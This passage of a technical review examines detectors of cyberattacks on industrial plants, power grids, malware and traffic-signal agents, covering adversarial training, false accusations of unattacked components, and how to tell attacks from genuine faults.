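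The search for attacks was probably thorough, since there were only three features. When Petrova and colleagues repeated it 10,000 times, the best expected gain ranged only from 58.37 to 58.75. The 5% false alarm limit is less realistic, because it allows 216 false alarms a day even with just one group of queries every 20 seconds. The attacker in the test also had exactly the aim assumed in training.

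### Training a demand predictor to resist surges

In *Mitigating Over-Generalization in Anomalous Power Consumption Detection using Adversarial Training*, Madabhushi and Dewri at the University of Denver studied attacks on electricity demand. The attacker takes over household devices such as water heaters, air conditioners and electric cars, and switches many of them on together to destabilise the grid. A detector in each household predicts the next minute's consumption from the previous 60 minutes and scores the prediction error.

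This design is weak because the surge soon becomes part of the data used for prediction. When a simulated attack added 12 kW from 3 to 6 a.m., the simplest of the three networks quickly began to predict the higher consumption, so the residual shrank and the attack looked normal. For the same reason, the network predicts too much consumption after a surge and raises false alarms.

To correct this, Madabhushi and Dewri altered 5% of the training examples. In each, they changed only the last of the 60 readings, by 4 to 13 kW, and trained the network to predict the original next value, so it learned not to follow a sudden jump. They compared three ways of computing the change from the network's gradient, which measures how the prediction error responds to each input. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step, and the other two take several smaller ones.

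This adaptation is limited because, in the one-step method, the current network determines only whether the reading goes up or down, and the size of the change is random. The method also picks the direction that reduces the prediction error, whereas adversarial training usually looks for inputs that increase it.

The test attacks did not adapt to the detector. Madabhushi and Dewri generated 2,000 patterns that added between 1 and 100 kW in 5% to 100% of minutes. The full amount appears at once in a sudden attack and builds up gradually over each attack period in a ramp. The table gives average results for the one-step method on their main data set.

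| Network | Adversarial training | Sudden attacks detected | False alarms | Ramps detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | No | 55.3% | 48.4% | 51.5% | 49.2% |
| Feed-forward | Yes | 98.6% | 5.0% | 79.6% | 5.5% |
| Recurrent | No | 51.4% | 44.1% | 52.4% | 45.5% |
| Recurrent | Yes | 95.1% | 12.2% | 86.0% | 14.5% |
| Convolutional and recurrent | No | 96.4% | 5.9% | 79.8% | 7.9% |
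| Convolutional and recurrent | Yes | 96.1% | 5.3% | 81.3% | 7.5% |

Adversarial training turned the two simpler networks from nearly useless detectors into good ones. The third was already good and hardly changed. Results on households in Mexico and Norway were similar. But more elaborate training did not always help. When trained with projected gradient descent, a multi-step method, the recurrent network caught only 55.7% of sudden attacks, with 38.7% false alarms.

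Madabhushi and Dewri also tried random changes of 4 to 13 kW in place of computed ones. These worked about as well for the feed-forward network, which suggests that most of its improvement came simply from training on surges. The recurrent network gained less and could still miss an extra 100 kW in about 80% of minutes. The third network did worse than it had without any such training.

Ramps reduced the detection rate of all three trained networks. In four cases that Madabhushi and Dewri examined more closely, the drop was at most 2 percentage points when attacks covered up to 30% of minutes, but 18 to 33 points when they covered at least 80%. A long ramp rises in small steps that resemble normal fluctuations. The third network's rate fell by about as much without adversarial training, so the training neither caused nor removed this weakness.

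It is harder to judge how much adversarial training harms performance on ordinary data. It kept the two simpler networks' predictions below 5 kW, whereas the feed-forward network's predictions had previously reached 50 kW. All the trained networks tended to predict too little, so a household that charges a car at 7 kW could look as if it were under attack. Madabhushi and Dewri acknowledge that genuine surges may cause false alarms but did not measure how many.

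The false alarm rates in the table do not fill this gap, because the detector divides each error by the average error so far, and attacks raise that average. Normal minutes in the test data therefore probably score lower than they would in a household that nobody has attacked. For two of the networks, the threshold was the 80th percentile of the scores on validation data. On similar data without attacks, about a fifth of minutes, or 288 a day, would exceed it.

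### Malware and a detector that adapt to each other

In these two studies, the simulated attacker exists only as a calculation. Luo (2026), in *Whetstones*, instead ran malware and defences against each other on virtual machines in an isolated network. The malware came in variants with different settings. The defence found and shut down the variants it could, and the survivors guided the design of the next generation.

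The core of Luo's detector is a small language model that learned normal behaviour from 116,000 harmless events on seven machines. After watching how the malware behaved, Luo added further checks, including one on how regularly a program acts. Luo therefore adapted the defence mostly by redesigning it by hand rather than by retraining it automatically.

| Round | Defence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed rules | No alerts and no variant removed, in 12 combinations of variant and defence level |
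| 2 | Regular patrols and deep sweeps | All nine variants removed |
| 3 | Regular patrols, with the sweep postponed | The longest-lived variant lasted 468 seconds |
| 4 | Regular patrols and one sweep in ten minutes | One of eight variants survived all three runs, and another survived two |

In the first round every variant survived, so selection could not favour any of them. By the fourth round, one variant could complete its tasks undetected by six patrols. It combined changes to two traits that the defence relied on. The final sweep deleted its files but left the program running. Luo proposed a second sweep to catch such programs but had not yet tested it. The attacker was therefore the last to adapt, and another round might have reversed the result.

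Luo reports that the detector caught 93% of the malware's activity with a false alarm rate of 3.84%, but these figures come from different tests. The 3.84% rate was measured on new machines after 20 minutes of calibration. In the test that removed parts of the detector one at a time, the full version caught 93% with 24.7% false alarms. The timing check alone caught 89.7% with 9.3% false alarms, while the model of normal behaviour alone caught 0.4%. Nearly all the detection therefore came from the timing check, which Luo had designed with this attacker in mind.

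### How far the training reaches

The main objection to adversarial training is that it protects only against attackers like the one simulated in training. Evaluations can miss this problem. *Phantomware* (2026) discusses EXE-scanner, a malware detector trained only on disguised malware and used alongside an existing detector. Adding EXE-scanner raised the detection rate from 91% to over 97%, but the test samples were made with the same attack methods as the training samples.

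Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, found that a detector's resistance to altered attacks is a poor indicator of how well it detects new ones. He trained four detectors on labelled network traffic and set each detector's threshold to give a 1% false alarm rate. One test altered known attacks by changing features an attacker controls, such as the size and timing of packets. The other left a whole family of attacks, such as port scans or botnet traffic, out of the training data and then tested the detectors on that family.

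The detectors still caught between 91% and 99.7% of attacks when the alterations at most roughly doubled a typical feature. A random forest caught 76% of attacks on average from families it had never seen, while XGBoost, another method based on decision trees, caught 40% and two neural networks caught 26% and 23%. Detectors trained only on normal traffic did not close the gap. The results show that detecting altered attacks and detecting new families are separate abilities, but none of the detectors had undergone adversarial training, so how well an adversarially trained detector would do on a new family remains unknown from these results.

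Luo's detector was tested against unfamiliar human attackers using a public data set recorded on 500 Windows computers, where a team of testers carried out three attack campaigns. The model learned from an earlier period without attacks. It caught about 82% of attack events on two computers in the first campaign, and 65% and 87% in the second. In the third, the testers worked slowly and imitated ordinary users, and the detection rates fell to 42% and 23%. The false alarm rate on computers that were not attacked ranged from 5% to 24%.

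One reply to the objection is to make the simulated attacks more varied. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025) links the success of such training to the diversity, quality and realism of the attacks. *REPLICANT* (2026) provides some evidence from malware detection. Its simulated attacker learns a general policy for disguising malware and produces many different samples as it learns. Detectors trained on these samples missed about 10% to 16% of attacks, whether the attacks came from this attacker or from a second one absent from training. The second attacker optimises each sample separately, and detectors trained on its samples missed 36% of its own attacks and 62% of the first attacker's.

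The more varied training made the detectors worse at first on ordinary samples, but most then did slightly better on malware that appeared later. The unfamiliar attacker still disguised known malware, so this test is closer to Zaro's altered attacks than to his new families. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) uses 20 search steps for its test attacks, four times as many as for its training attacks, so a detector is less likely to pass just because the search was weak.

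A second defence is to build resistance into the detector's structure. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) does this with *monotone* detectors, in which adding a feature to a program can raise its malware score but never lower it. An attacker therefore cannot hide malware by padding it with harmless content, and the defender can be sure of this without simulating attacks. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who can remove or replace suspicious features. Randomised smoothing, another structural defence, bases each decision on many randomly altered copies of a file, but the same paper reports that it made a Windows malware detector much less accurate.

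The DNS study suggests a third reply. Its attacker can choose any combination of the three features within fixed bounds, so the search includes attacks that nobody has recorded. The objection then applies to the choice of features and of how to measure the attacker's gain. The features miss an attacker who sends the data by another route. Stealing a single short password counts as a small gain by the study's measure, but may do great harm.

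### Effects on components the attacker did not touch

Most of these simulators leave out secondary effects. The DNS study adds the attacker's queries to those of ordinary users, whose behaviour stays the same even if the attack slows the network. Zaro changes what the attacker sends but keeps the victim's responses fixed.

Madabhushi and Dewri examined secondary effects, but separately from the training. They simulated a small power grid and raised its load by 30 MW. Brief increases disturbed the grid's frequency but left it within the safe range. A sustained increase pulled the frequency below 58.2 Hz, and a generator failed. The detector's training data include none of these effects because they contain only one household's consumption. Luo's malware ran on real operating systems, so its actions could affect other programs, but Luo did not separate those effects from the malware's own activity.

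The omission matters for a detector that compares components. If a simulator raises unit 1 in the chain to 13 but leaves units 2 and 3 at 8 and 4, unit 2 is 2.4, or 12 standard deviations, below its predicted value of 10.4. A detector can learn to recognise attacks by this mismatch. If a real attacker drives unit 1 to 13, the other units follow and the mismatch never appears. The detector would do very well in the simulated test but could miss the real attack.

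### Fixed-baseline and attack-aware detectors compared

Attack-aware detectors, whether they adapt their thresholds or their whole model, are most useful when the operator can say in advance what an attacker can do and wants to achieve. An operator who is less sure can also run a fixed-baseline detector, though using both will raise more false alarms.

| | Fixed baseline | Attack-aware |
|---|---|---|
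| Data needed | Clean normal data | Normal data, plus a model of what the attacker can do, knows and wants |
| Guarantees | A conformal test limits false alarms if normal behaviour does not change. It does not limit missed attacks. | Some methods limit the damage from the attacks they model, if the search finds the worst one. With neural networks, this is usually only an estimate. |
| False alarms | The threshold determines the rate, which can rise as normal behaviour drifts. | Training can include a limit, but drift can still break it, and genuine surges may resemble the training attacks. |
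| Unfamiliar attacks | It can catch attacks that look unusual, but misses those that resemble normal behaviour. | It may catch attacks that resemble the simulated ones. It can be less sensitive elsewhere if training moved the false alarm budget towards the expected attacks. |

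## How one manipulation makes other parts look abnormal

When an attacker manipulates one component, alarms may also go off at components the attacker never touched. These components are *innocent*, and a detector that identifies one as manipulated makes a *false accusation*. Unlike a false alarm, a false accusation occurs during a real attack, but it sends the operator to the wrong component.

The secondary effect on a component is the difference between its value and the value it would have had without the manipulation, given the same noise and other inputs:

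secondary effect on j = x_j (with the manipulation) − x_j (without it)

In the chain, raising unit 1 by 4 changes unit 2 by exactly 3.2, whatever the noise. A simulator can measure this by running twice with the same random numbers, once with the change and once without. The operator of a real plant sees only one of the two values and has to estimate the other.

An anomaly score compares a component's reading with a prediction, so a component that wasn't manipulated can get an abnormal score because the prediction has changed, even if the component itself hasn't.

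### Four routes to an abnormal score

*Physical coupling* carries an effect through the material or energy that components exchange. *Coupled Attention Networks for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2023) describes how an attack on a motorised valve in the WADI water distribution testbed also affected the next stage of the plant.

Controllers spread a manipulation's effects when they act on a false or disturbed reading. In the SWaT testbed, controllers set pumps and valves based on sensor readings. *From Graphs to Gradients* (2026) analyses an attack on the testbed that combined a falsified tank level with an overflow.

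When agents respond to one another, an effect on one spreads to others through their decisions. A self-driving car brakes when the car ahead does, and a traffic signal has to handle the queue that a neighbouring signal releases.

The remaining route is through the detector's own inputs. A conditional baseline predicts each component from the readings of others, so one false reading can distort several predictions. *Learning Graph Structures with Transformer for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2021) reports predictions that stayed too high during an attack on a WADI valve. It notes that an attack can severely affect the results for closely related sensors that the attacker left alone, and presents this as helpful for detection.

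A manipulation can spread through physics, controllers or other agents and change how an unmanipulated component behaves. Corrupted inputs change only the detector's prediction for that component. This is not strictly a secondary effect, but the operator sees the same kind of alarm.

### Three attacks on the chain

Three attacks on the chain show how much the result depends on the baseline. In the first, the attacker forces unit 1 to 14, which raises unit 2 to 11.2 and unit 3 to 5.6. In the second, the attacker forces unit 2 to 11.2 while unit 1 stays at 10, which raises unit 3 to 5.6. In the third, the attacker changes only unit 2's reported value, from 8 to 11.2, so unit 3 stays at 4.

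The table gives the size of each score in standard deviations, leaving out noise. The threshold is 3. Unit 1 has no upstream unit, so the baseline that uses the upstream unit compares unit 1 with its own mean.

| Attack | Unit | Reading | Score against its own range | Score given the unit upstream | Score given both other units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 forced to 14 | 1 | 14 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
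| | 2 | 11.2 | 3.9 | 0 | 0 |
| | 3 | 5.6 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit 2 forced to 11.2 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 15.5 |
| | 2 | 11.2 | 3.9 | 16 | 14.3 |
| | 3 | 5.6 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit 2's reading falsified to 11.2 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 15.5 |
| | 2 | 11.2 | 3.9 | 16 | 17.9 |
| | 3 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

When the attacker forces unit 1 to 14, a marginal baseline flags all three units. Unit 1 has the highest score by only a small margin, and with ordinary noise, unit 2 scores higher in about 31% of intervals, even if the attacker holds unit 1 at exactly 14. The baseline that uses the upstream unit flags only unit 1, because units 2 and 3 have the values expected from their inputs.

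The conditional baseline also does well when the attacker forces unit 2. It flags only unit 2, while the marginal baseline flags units 2 and 3.

When unit 2's reading is false, the marginal baseline does better on unit 3 than the conditional one. Unit 3 is working normally at 4, and the marginal baseline gives it a score of 0. The conditional baseline uses unit 2's false value of 11.2 to predict 5.6 for unit 3, so it gives unit 3 a score of 8. Conditional baselines therefore prevent some normal units from being flagged but cause others to be flagged.

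The manipulated unit raises an alarm in these examples, but it may not if the false value lies within the unit's usual range. If the attacker changes unit 1's reading to 12, for example, unit 1 scores 2 and raises no alarm. The detector now predicts 9.6 for unit 2, which still reads 8, so unit 2 scores 8 and is the only unit the detector flags.

In a real case from WADI, an attacker sent false readings from a flow sensor, all within its normal range. According to *Graph Neural Network-Based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2021), the highest anomaly score went to a valve that the attacker had not touched. The detector had learned that the valve and the flow change together, but the valve had not changed. The paper says that a high score may point to the attacked sensor or to one closely related to it. *Edge Conditional Node Update Graph Neural Network* (2024) reports that another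 detector also gave the valve a high score, and calls the identification correct. That is fair if it only means that the detector noticed something, but replacing the valve would not have stopped the attack.

### Predicting each component from all the others

The last column of the table is for a detector that predicts each unit from both of the others. Many detectors work this way because the designer doesn't need to know which component drives which. When the attacker forces unit 2, this detector gives its highest score to unit 1, which is upstream of the attack and working normally. In normal operation, a high value at unit 2 almost always means a high value at unit 1, so the detector scores unit 1's value of 10 as abnormal. When the attacker forces unit 1, the detector raises no alarm because the three readings are consistent with each other.

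Engineers who diagnose faults in plants and aircraft use the term *smearing* when a fault in one sensor makes healthy sensors look abnormal. *PCA Methods and Evidence Based Filtering for Robust Aircraft Sensor Fault Diagnosis* (2022) compares two ways of dividing an overall anomaly score among the sensors. The traditional method uses each sensor's contribution to the score. The other, *reconstruction-based contribution*, measures how far the score would fall if the sensor's reading were replaced with the best-fitting value. When only one sensor is faulty, the traditional method may give a healthy sensor a higher contribution than the faulty one, but reconstruction-based contribution never does, provided the normal variation in the readings is negligible compared with the fault.

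In the chain, this guarantee keeps working sensors from being blamed for one bad sensor, but not for a disturbance that spreads through the process. If the overall score is the distance of the three readings from normal, allowing for how they vary together, then each unit's reconstruction-based contribution is the square of its score in the last column. With the false reading, unit 2 has the highest score, as the guarantee requires. When the attacker forces unit 2, the change spreads to unit 3, so two readings depart from their normal values and the guarantee no longer applies.

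Healthy variables can score high even when a method ranks the true source first. *Structured Sparsity Modeling for Improved Multivariate Statistical Analysis based Fault Isolation* (2020) simulated a process with 15 variables and a bias in one sensor. Reconstruction-based contribution identified the right sensor but also gave high values to four of the 14 healthy variables.

### Loops

Influence in the chain runs one way, so without noise the disturbance began at the first unit to change. A feedback loop soon makes the origin harder to identify. Suppose a rise in unit 3 raises unit 1 by 1.5 times as much, and an effect takes one interval to pass along each link. An attacker starts pushing unit 2 up by 2 and keeps pushing. The table shows how far each unit rises above normal.

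| Interval | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Eventually | 3.75 | 5 | 2.5 |

Only the first two intervals show that unit 2 moved first, and noise can easily hide such small steps. From interval 3 on, the rises come in the order 1, 2, 3, as they would if the attack had begun at unit 1. An operator who gets a reading only every third interval sees all three units rise at once.

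A conditional baseline can still find the source if it includes the return link. In the final state, unit 1's rise accounts for 0.8 × 3.75 = 3 of unit 2's rise of 5, leaving a rise of 2 unexplained. Units 1 and 3 have exactly the values their inputs predict. A baseline that compares unit 1 with a fixed mean would flag unit 1 as well.

A feedback controller can also make the manipulated component look normal. Suppose that, in the original chain, a controller adjusts unit 1 until unit 3 reads 4, and an attacker adds 1.6 to unit 3's reading. The controller lowers unit 1 to 6. Unit 2 falls to 4.8 and unit 3 to 2.4, which the false sensor reports as 4. The marginal scores are now 4.0 for unit 1, 3.9 for unit 2 and 0 for unit 3, so the detector flags both unmanipulated units and misses the manipulated one. A baseline that predicts unit 3 from unit 2 gives 2.4, so the false reading scores 8. This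 baseline still flags unit 1 unless it also takes the controller's command into account.

### How often detectors accuse the wrong component

In early work on real plants, Kravchik and Shabtai reported in *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2019) that a neural network that models all components together could almost always identify the attacked one. The network also identified related components that the attack had influenced.

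In *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024) point out that this evaluation covered only ten of SWaT's 32 attacks and that the network located eight of those ten correctly. They tested the idea on 156 manipulations: 43 in SWaT, 24 in WADI and 89 in a simulation of the Tennessee-Eastman chemical process. For each manipulation, they ranked the components by anomaly score at the moment the detector first raised an alarm and recorded the manipulated component's rank.

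| Detector | Manipulations detected | Manipulated component ranked first | Ranked in the top ten | Average position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive model (each component by itself) | 128 | 8% | 35% | Top 38% |
| PASAD (each component by itself) | 130 | 18% | 47% | Top 30% |
| Convolutional network (all together) | 103 | 39% | 68% | Top 19% |
| Gated recurrent network (all together) | 86 | 30% | 72% | Top 14% |
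| Long short-term memory network (all together) | 113 | 24% | 66% | Top 17% |

The autoregressive model predicts each component from its own past, and PASAD checks whether each component's recent pattern departs from its usual one. Neither uses the relations between components. Fung and colleagues think this is why both are especially likely to attribute the anomaly to components that merely respond to the manipulation. A marginal baseline shows the same weakness under the attack that forces unit 1 to 14.

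Modelling the components together helped, but the top-ranked component was still the wrong one in 61% to 76% of cases. These figures slightly overstate how often the wrong component was blamed, because manipulating two components at once counts as two cases and only one component can rank first. The 67 manipulations in SWaT and WADI came from 47 attacks, so even a perfect ranking would have put the right component first in at most 87% of all 156 manipulations. The detectors also caught different sets of manipulations, which makes small differences between their results hard to interpret.

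Secondary effects can help a detector notice an attack while making the source harder to find. In one SWaT attack, an attacker raised a chemical sensor's reading, which caused the plant to shut down its reverse-osmosis stage. The error at that sensor was too small to trigger the gated recurrent network's alarm. The alarm came more than 100 seconds later, after other parts of the plant had responded and raised the total error, and by then many components looked abnormal.

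Newer methods have not removed the problem. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) lists results for a method designed to trace causes. In 14 of 36 SWaT attacks, the method's leading candidates included none of the attacked components. Blaming the wrong components also takes up staff time. Three of the seven plant operators and security specialists whom Fung and colleagues surveyed complained that false positives caused fruitless searches.

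### Attacked traffic signals

Congestion spreads from junction to junction, so a compromised traffic signal can make its uncompromised neighbours perform badly. In *BARD-MARL*, Murimi (2026) tried to identify the compromised signals in simulated grids of 25 and 100 junctions. A separate agent controls each junction and learns which neighbours' information to use through an existing method, BayesG.

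Murimi compromised 10%, 20% or 30% of the agents by keeping signals in a single phase, inverting their queue data, feeding them random noise, or coordinating several signals to target the same phase.

One of the detector's two sources of evidence is a graph of each agent's behaviour. The method sorts traffic conditions into eight types and makes a node for each combination of condition type and action that occurred. Links record how often the agent moved between nodes. A signal stuck in one phase has an unusually small graph, with at most eight nodes. The detector also records other features, including the agent's average reward and how varied its actions are.

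The other source is the set of probabilities q with which an agent uses information from each neighbour. BayesG starts from an assumption that each link is in use with probability 0.2, and the detector measures the departure from it, averaged over time and added up over the neighbours:

q log(q/0.2) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/0.8)

A link with a probability of 0.2 adds nothing, while one with a probability of 0.8 adds 0.83.

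Murimi tested each source alone and also combined them, either by averaging two suspicion scores or by giving all the features to one isolation forest. The table gives the AUC, averaged over the three proportions of compromised agents.

| Agents | Evidence | Inverted data | Random noise | Single phase | Coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Behaviour | 0.589 | 0.541 | 0.584 | 0.602 |
| 25 | Communication | 0.719 | 0.538 | 0.289 | 0.324 |
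| 25 | Both, averaged | 0.752 | 0.530 | 0.364 | 0.392 |
| 25 | Both, one forest | 0.636 | 0.488 | 0.592 | 0.607 |
| 25 | Lowest reward | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 100 | Behaviour | 0.503 | 0.524 | 0.895 | 0.880 |
| 100 | Communication | 0.331 | 0.348 | 0.340 | 0.341 |
| 100 | Both, averaged | 0.388 | 0.411 | 0.742 | 0.721 |
| 100 | Both, one forest | 0.571 | 0.541 | 0.905 | 0.889 |
| 100 | Lowest reward | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

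No version works well against every attack. On the large grid, behaviour is strong evidence of an attack when signals stay in one phase or act together, but it is hardly better than chance at detecting false data. Communication alone is worse than chance at detecting false data there. Its AUC of 0.34 means that an uncompromised junction looks more suspicious than a compromised one in about two thirds of random pairs. A simple check for unusual observations did better on the large grid than all four versions against inverted data (AUC 0.628) and noise (AUC 0.607).

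The table's reward-ranking baseline flags the agents with the lowest total reward, so it would be a natural way to test whether spreading congestion causes agents to be wrongly flagged. Its AUC is exactly 0.500 for every attack on both grids, and Murimi doesn't explain why. If the rewards were noisy but uninformative, the AUC should still vary a little around 0.5. An exact 0.500 would result if all agents had the same score, for instance because they all received one shared reward. The result therefore does not establish that congestion makes individual rewards misleading.

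Murimi also gave the detector the true share of compromised agents, and it flagged that many. F1 therefore equals the share of flagged agents that were actually compromised, so it can be used to work out the false positives, which the paper doesn't count. The best results came on the large grid with ten junctions compromised, or 10% of the agents. There the single forest reached an AUC of 0.982 against both single-phase and coordinated attacks, with F1 scores of 0.76 and 0.78. On average, more than two of the ten flagged junctions had not been compromised, despite an AUC close to 1. In the best results on the small grid, the F1 scores were 0.50 and 0.48, so about half the flagged junctions were false positives.

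An operator wouldn't know the share of compromised agents. If the operator assumed 20% when the true figure was 10%, they would flag 20 junctions on the large grid, at least ten of them wrongly. If there were no attack, all 20 would be false alarms.

These errors matter if the system acts on them. Murimi tried cutting the communication links of flagged agents, but this did not meet the success criteria set in advance, and in one test with random noise it made traffic significantly worse. Murimi does not report whether cutting off uncompromised junctions caused the harm, or whether the wrongly flagged junctions were neighbours of compromised ones. They may well have been, because a junction with a permanent queue sees fewer types of traffic and so has a smaller behaviour graph too.

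### Teammates pushed off their policies

In the traffic study the secondary effects are a by-product of the attack. Lischke, Rahman and colleagues (2022), in *LSTM-Based Anomalous Behavior Detection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied an attacker who aims for them. The attacker controls one agent in a team and chooses its actions to change what the teammates do as much as possible. In symbols, the attacker maximises the sum over time of

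KL( p(teammates' actions | normal action) ‖ p(teammates' actions | adversarial action) )

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose a teammate normally chooses between two actions with probabilities of 95% and 5%. If the compromised agent blocks its path and these become 20% and 80%, the divergence is about 1.3. The innocent teammate now spends most of its time on an action that it used to take rarely.

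The detector uses long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, which carry information forward from earlier steps in a sequence. One network first labels each moment as normal or abnormal. If the label is normal, separate networks predict each agent's action from recent states and actions. The detector treats the moment as normal only if every agent's actual action had a high enough predicted probability. The minimum was 10% in games with five actions and 5% in StarCraft II, which has nine.

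This rule detects abnormal moments but does not identify which agent is compromised. In the example, the teammate's unusual action can raise the alarm if its network has not learned how the teammate reacts to being blocked. The rule also raises more false alarms than checking a single agent would, because any agent can trigger it. If each of three agents independently takes an action below the limit in 2% of normal moments, at least one of them does so in about 6%.

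Lischke and colleagues tested the detector in StarCraft II and two simpler games, against an attacker who acted for 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of each episode. In the white-box tests with a 25% attack rate, the detector caught 83% to 91% of attacked moments, but only 28% to 39% of the moments it flagged were attacks. At a 50% attack rate, it caught 92% to 99% of attacked moments, and 88% to 96% of the moments it flagged were attacks. They attribute the low precision at the 25% rate to training the detector on equal numbers of normal and attacked moments, a balance the test data did not match.

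Another possibility is that teammates remain in unusual positions after an attack stops, so moments labelled as normal still show its effects. The results do not distinguish between these explanations. They also do not include how often teammates were wrongly flagged, although this could be calculated from the separate predictions for each agent. Observers that score each teammate individually, like those of Kazari and colleagues, at least identify a specific agent, but that agent could still be reacting to the real attacker.

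### Effects on fixed and attack-aware detectors

With a fixed marginal baseline, secondary effects cause a single manipulation to raise several alarms. This gives the detector more chances to notice the attack, but an operator who treats each alarm as a separate event may think that several components have failed. If the operator refreshes the baseline during the attack, it also absorbs the disturbed values of components that were not manipulated, which can cause swamping later. A fixed conditional baseline avoids many of these alarms as long as its inputs are accurate and the relations between components have not changed.

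Attack-aware thresholds can fail if the attack comes by a route the operator didn't plan for. For an attacker who physically controls one unit in the chain, the best thresholds were about 2.65 for unit 1, 10.6 for unit 2 and 5.3 for unit 3. If the attacker instead sends a false reading of 12 at unit 1, the scores are 2, 8 and 0, so no unit raises an alarm. With equal thresholds of 3, unit 2 would have raised an alarm, which would have pointed to the wrong unit but would have been the only sign of the attack.

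Adversarial training can teach a detector to flag components that were not attacked, even if the simulator includes secondary effects. This happens when the simulator labels every disturbed component as attacked.

### Secondary effects as a decoy

An attacker can also deliberately make working parts look faulty. The false reading of 12 at unit 1 leads the operator to inspect unit 2, which is working properly. Finding nothing wrong, the operator may dismiss the alarm and any that follow. *Data Framing Attack on State Estimation* (Kim, Tong and Thomas, 2013) showed that an attacker on a power grid can make correct meters look faulty so that the control centre discards them, and that this requires compromising only about half as many meters as a fully hidden attack.

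The decoy works only if somebody responds to the alarm in the wrong way, and the attacker has to know how the detector relates the components. The same relations make it harder for an attacker to avoid alarms altogether, because the scores of unmanipulated components must also stay within their thresholds, as in the plant that Ghafouri and colleagues studied.

Simpler tactics can also hide the source. Fung and colleagues compared a sudden change in a sensor with a slow ramp in five simulated cases. The ramp delayed the convolutional network's alarm from 200 to 1,232 seconds on average, which gave the effects about 17 more minutes to spread. The manipulated sensor's average rank fell from the top 7.5% to the top 14.7%. For the gated recurrent network, the rank hardly changed, from 6.4% to 7.2%, although that network's alarm came even later. A delay therefore does not always hide the source,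 and five cases are too few to show when it will.

A decoy does more harm if the system automatically discards data or disconnects a component because of a high score. In the chain, discarding unit 2's readings would remove the only evidence against unit 1. An operator can reduce this risk by keeping the suspected component's data until an independent measurement confirms that the component is at fault.

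## Telling an attack from a genuine fault

An operator who knows which component is disturbed must still find out whether an attacker caused the disturbance. Suppose a legitimate surge in demand takes unit 1 of the chain to 14. The other two units respond exactly as they do when an attacker forces unit 1 to 14, so the anomaly scores are the same in both cases, whichever baseline the detector uses.

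### How evidence changes the odds

Bayes' theorem has a convenient form for comparing two explanations:

odds of attack after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | attack) / P(evidence | genuine anomaly)

The fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose 1% of disturbances like this one are attacks, so the odds of an attack are 1 to 99. The readings are equally likely under both explanations, so their likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 99. Collecting more of the same readings doesn't help, because each new one also has a ratio of 1.

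Now suppose the network log shows a login from an unknown computer just before the rise. If such a login accompanies 50% of attacks but only 1% of surges, the likelihood ratio is 50. The odds of an attack become 50 to 99, a probability of 50/149 or about 34%, so a surge is still more likely.

A second clue with the same ratio would raise the probability to 96% if it is independent of the first. An automatic alert triggered by the same login would leave it at 34%. Evidence can also favour the innocent explanation. If a customer's order for extra output is 20 times more likely with a surge than with an attack, finding one lowers the probability of an attack from the original 1% to about 0.05%. An attacker who knows the order book could wait for a day with such an order.

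The number of affected components is another clue. *Resilience to Denial-of-Service and Integrity Attacks* (2021) calls the distinction between attack and fault "somewhat arbitrary" when only one input is compromised, and treats several compromised inputs as a more likely sign of an attack. If two pumps fail independently, each on one day in 1,000, both will fail on the same day only once in a million days. But pumps that share a power supply can fail together far more often, so the operator has to rule out a common cause before concluding that there was an attack.

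### When measurements are enough

Measurements can separate faults from attacks if the two push the system in different directions. Roy and Dey (2023), in *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks*, developed this idea for a linear plant:

dx/dt = Ax + Bu + η

Here x lists the plant's state variables, such as temperatures and pressures, u lists the controller's commands, and η is an unknown disturbance. An attacker who adds α to the commands produces η = Bα. A fault of size f produces η = Ef, where the matrix E describes how faults act on the plant. Engineers can obtain E by studying how the equipment fails.

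A filter estimates η by running a simulated copy of the plant alongside the real one. It keeps pushing the copy towards the measured state, and once the two agree, the smoothed push equals the disturbance. Roy and Dey then compute

M = (distance from η to the nearest possible attack) − (distance from η to the nearest possible fault)

A negative M indicates an attack, a positive M a fault, and zero means that the two are indistinguishable.

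The example has two state variables, with B = (3, 2) and E = (2, 5). Attacks therefore lie on one line through the origin and faults on another, about 35 degrees apart. The table gives the distances for disturbances of size 1.

| Disturbance | η | Distance to attack line | Distance to fault line | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | (3, 2) | 0 | 2.04 | −2.04 |
| Fault | (2, 5) | 3.05 | 0 | 3.05 |

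Roy and Dey simulated one gradually growing fault and one attack that drove both state variables to 1. The sign of M was correct in both cases once the filter had settled. In the fault case, the sign was wrong or zero for the first 0.2 seconds.

The theory has two main results. First, the filter's estimate reaches the true disturbance in finite time if the plant is stable by itself and the push is strong enough for the largest possible disturbance. Second, the rule for reading M follows directly from M's definition. Neither result gives the probability of a correct verdict when the measurements are noisy. In the example, a fault of size 0.1 produces η = (0.2, 0.5), and an estimation error of about 0.16 can reverse the verdict.

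The results also require that the operator can measure every state variable, that the attacker has not falsified the sensors, and that a fault and an attack never occur together.

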